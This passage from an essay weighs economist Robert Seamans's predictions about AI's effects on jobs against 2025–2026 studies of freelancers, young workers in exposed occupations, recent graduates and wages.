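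Other researchers have looked more directly at work and earnings. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study of Upwork by Hui and colleagues, in which freelancers in exposed occupations lost about 2% of their contracts and 5% of their earnings. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) used the language-modelling scores to identify exposed freelance markets and found displacement and stronger competition. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that after ChatGPT's launch, work and earnings fell for translators but rose for web developers, who are a better example of what Seamans predicts than anything in his own study.

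These results apply only partly to employees. As Brookings points out, Upwork's clients buy short-term and usually remote projects, while employment contracts are slow to change. An employee's job also usually combines many tasks, such as answering emails, attending meetings and managing staff, and AI may be able to do only some of them. Employers will therefore probably react more slowly than Upwork's clients did.

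A slower reaction could still be more painful for the people it affects. A freelancer who loses one client may have others and can bid in a new category the next day, while an employee usually depends on a single salary. Employers can also reduce exposed work without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. The loss would then fall on people looking for their first job, who would not appear in a study of established freelancers.

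## 2025 and 2026: his fullest statement and the employment data

Seamans gave the fullest account of his views in his November 2025 interview with Singh. He divided jobs into those that AI will eliminate, create or change, and said that people pay too much attention to the jobs it will eliminate and too little to those it will change, which are the largest group.

He didn't estimate how many jobs each group contains. The third group can include job losses, for example if a bank replaces ten analysts with six who use AI.

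In CBS News' *Want to work in AI?*, Seamans named some of the new jobs he expects. Companies would hire people to explain AI to managers, "AI auditors" to test systems for bias and factual errors, and instructors to teach employees to use AI. He did not estimate how many people would do this work.

### The argument from earlier technologies

Seamans's optimism is still based on the history of general-purpose technologies, which he told Singh had added jobs, raised incomes and often made work more enjoyable. As in 2019, he expected AI to raise the economic growth rate by at least 10%, for example from 2% a year to 2.2%. He called forecasts that AI would double growth "wildly optimistic".

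He does not expect these gains soon. Firms may take three to five years to adjust to a new technology, and the whole economy five to ten. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the economy-wide gains would arrive between late 2027 and late 2032, so employment data from 2026 cannot show whether he is right about the long run. But job losses could come sooner, because an employer can stop hiring junior staff well before it works out how to make new products with AI.

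The comparison with earlier technologies also assumes that people will still have other work to move to. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, attribute continued employment and rising wages in earlier waves of innovation to how general human abilities are. When machines took over one kind of work, people could learn another. Being able to learn new work would help people much less if AI could do most of that work too.

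AI has also improved very quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a set of software engineering problems of which AI systems solved 4.4% in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. A factory owner who spent five years rearranging production around electric motors could expect motors to do much the same job at the end, whereas a firm that spends five years adapting to AI will finish with very different AI. This might slow the adjustment, because the firm has to keep changing its plans, or speed it up, if AI can do some of the reorganising.

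Seamans answered that technologists see rapid progress in the laboratory and underestimate the obstacles outside it. He reminded Singh that in 2019 Elon Musk had predicted fleets of driverless Teslas by the following year.

His research on robots is stronger evidence for this answer than one missed deadline. He estimates that only 1% to 2% of US firms use robots, and that even in the motor industry the share was recently 17% to 18%. Manufacturers often rely on "robot integrators", engineering firms that build a trial version of a production line, work out how to fit a robot into it, and install it at the factory. Seamans and his co-authors found many more robots in areas with integrators than in similar areas without them, although they could not fully establish whether integrators attracted robots or the reverse.

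Software is easier to adopt than a robot. The November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cites a survey in which 46% of US adults were using language models at work by mid-2025. But Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) report in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* that only about 9% of businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap fits Seamans's view that employees can start using a tool long before their employer reorganises around it.

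### What he predicts and what he hopes for

Seamans told Singh that "quite a bit of substitution is likely" in finance, insurance and real estate, and that there is some early evidence of it. For example, he said firms may need fewer entry-level analysts.

In 2019 he had predicted more augmentation than substitution, but in this interview he said only that he "would hope there is more augmentation than substitution". The weaker wording doesn't show that he changed his mind, because he was describing what he would tell a government, and earlier in the interview he still expected AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies that had increased employment. But his hope isn't further evidence for the prediction.

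He hopes for augmentation because substitution mostly means doing the same tasks a little more cheaply, while people working with AI might create new products and much more growth. A country might therefore prefer augmentation, but an employer may still make more money by cutting its wage bill.

A month later, Seamans told Fortune that AI is "often a scapegoat" for layoffs (Burleigh, 2025, *Is AI really killing finance and banking jobs?*). Companies find it easier to blame AI than weak demand, tariffs or their own overhiring after the pandemic. Employment at the big banks gives his view some support. Goldman Sachs had several rounds of layoffs in 2025, but in September it had about 1,800 more employees than a year earlier.

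However, a bank's total workforce can grow while it hires fewer juniors. Mike Abbott of the consultancy Accenture told Burleigh that many banks hoped to use AI to avoid hiring for 24 months. Seamans's two statements are compatible because AI could reduce banks' need for junior analysts even if executives exaggerate its role in layoffs.

In his January 2026 slides, Seamans suggested, as a "maybe", that AI could help people who have to change jobs. If AI helps beginners learn faster, moving to a new occupation should be easier. He cited research on customer service, software, writing, law and consulting. But those studies measured how well people did work they already had, and a person changing occupation first has to persuade someone to hire them. One of the Microsoft grants on Seamans's CV is for research on AI and changing jobs.

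### Track AI closely, regulate it little

Seamans worries that regulation would slow innovation. He told Singh that if he had to choose, he would not regulate AI. He made a partial exception for cases where the US might benefit from setting standards before other countries do.

Seamans would put more public money into tracking AI's effects on workers. The Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI, but he wants data from each workplace, as he did for robots. Governments could then decide which policies the evidence justifies. Collecting that evidence takes time, however, and if entry-level hiring falls gradually, several years of graduates could lose out before the government acts.

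He opposes a universal basic income, mainly because he thinks it is politically unrealistic. He puts the cost of paying every adult $1,000 a month at about $3 trillion a year, before any extra tax the government might collect from better-off recipients. By his figures, the Inflation Reduction Act under President Biden and President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" each cost about $1 trillion over ten years.

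Seamans would rather improve existing policies, for example by expanding health care programmes for people who lose their jobs or increasing the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements low earnings. The credit requires earnings, so it would help people who end up in worse-paid work more than people who can't find work.

### A test that used his own score

Eckhardt and Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, used the AIOE to look for job losses. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure and followed the workers in each. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed.

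They also checked whether exposed workers were giving up work or moving to safer occupations. The share leaving the labour force was lowest in the most exposed group and had been roughly flat since 2022. Moves to less exposed occupations were below their 2018 level. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment had risen slowly whether or not their work was exposed.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with four other measures of exposure. On two of them, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 and 0.3 points. The other results were broadly similar.

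The test is evidence against a large wave of job losses by early 2025, but it does not show that AI helped exposed workers. These workers are better paid and more educated than others, and may have done better for those reasons.

A comparison by exposure can also miss some of the people AI displaces. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, so she has time to do some of the others' work, and the firm dismisses one of the less skilled workers. The most exposed worker keeps her job, and the loss appears in a less exposed occupation.

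### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. They used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, and adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, such as a general cut in hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 revision has data up to June 2026 and a simpler main figure. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms present throughout the period. They divided occupations into five groups by an estimate of how much language models could speed up each occupation's tasks. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three.

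If employment in November 2022 is set at 100, the exposed groups are now at 89 and the others at 110. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 divided by 110 is about 0.81). By the same calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The older 16% figure was calculated differently, so it is not directly comparable.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs, and it remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations. Seamans described a similar pattern in finance, but this one extends well beyond that industry.

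Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to separate substitution from augmentation, which the AIOE cannot do. They used records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, classified by whether Claude automates a task or helps a person with it. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with about 10% lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds. An equivalent increase in use that helps people was associated with about 2% higher growth among workers aged 41 to 49 and no clear change among the youngest.

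These results fit Seamans's claim that AI can do both, but substitution has the larger association with employment and affects the least experienced workers. The researchers suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from practice. This could eventually hurt older workers too, since today's juniors need jobs to gain that practice.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

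The payroll study does not establish that AI caused the gap. Young workers in exposed occupations had done unusually well early in the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment rose by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier gain, leaving about 17 that need another explanation.

Interest rates are one possible explanation, because they began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that job advertisements in exposed occupations were already declining more than those in other occupations in 2022. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, their estimate hardly changed. The gap also kept widening after rates had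 peaked.

Adjusting for education makes much more difference. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the relative fall in the most exposed group shrank from about 18 percentage points to about 9. In a second sample it shrank from 19 to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have harmed young graduates. But AI may do the most harm in occupations that rely on formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

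The firms in the sample may not be typical either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data, but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error that included zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, the researchers attribute part of the difference to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. They also report that the estimates adjusted for each firm's hiring, which had produced the 16% figure, now depend more on the choice of method.

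The fall in entry-level hiring at the sampled firms is therefore well documented, but it is much less certain how large the fall is across the country and how much of it AI caused.

### New graduates in 2026

If AI is closing off entry-level work, recent graduates should be having trouble finding jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many had just left university. It had not jumped from earlier summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees.

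Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment. Including them made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate still showed no significant increase in summer 2026.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper from the same month, is less reassuring. It groups graduates by subject. Among those with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

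Both results can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but takes a job in a shop earns less without adding to unemployment. An average for all graduates can also hide a fall in one group. If a fifth of graduates have highly exposed degrees, their employment rate falls by 5 points, and nothing changes for the rest, the rate for all graduates falls by only 1 point.

Seamans argues that people move to where demand is stronger. In the Census result, some of these graduates do seem to have moved, but to sectors that pay less.

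### Why the studies disagree

The three studies with the most detailed comparisons asked different questions:

| Study | Main group | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | Workers of all ages in the most exposed fifth of occupations | Workers in less exposed occupations | Unemployment to early 2025 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | Workers of the same age in the other three fifths | Employment to June 2026 |
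| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates | Older graduates and young people without degrees | Unemployment in summer 2026 |

The choice of exposure measure explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with the AIOE, its language and image versions, and two other measures. Each time, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth had fallen by 10% to 13% since November 2022. Analyses using the same score can therefore show no problem among workers in general but a marked one among the youngest.

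Sample size matters more. Eckhardt and Goldschlag and Fairlie and Wu all used the Current Population Survey. Brookings points out that this survey is much smaller than the payroll data, which makes it hard to study narrow age groups at different levels of exposure. A real fall in employment among young workers in exposed occupations could therefore go undetected. The payroll data include enough young workers, but they cover only ADP's customers and overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations relative to the whole economy.

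Unemployment and employment figures also measure different things. A person who gives up looking for work is officially counted as neither employed nor unemployed. An unemployed graduate who has never had a job has no previous occupation to score for exposure.

### Why steady employment is not evidence of augmentation

Total employment in the payroll sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

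Total employment can hold steady even while employment among young workers falls. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Young workers in those groups were therefore less than 6% of all employees, so an 11% fall in their number reduces total employment by only about 0.6%, which ordinary growth elsewhere more than offsets.

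Employment could also hold steady without augmentation, either because few firms have changed how they work or because firms find other work for people whom AI replaces in some tasks.

Employment can hold steady while workers become worse off. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations with high AI use after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was largest among low earners. They think firms are keeping the gains from higher productivity instead of passing them on in wages.

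Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers, so the evidence on wages is not settled either. Their pay data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the highly paid occupations most exposed to AI.
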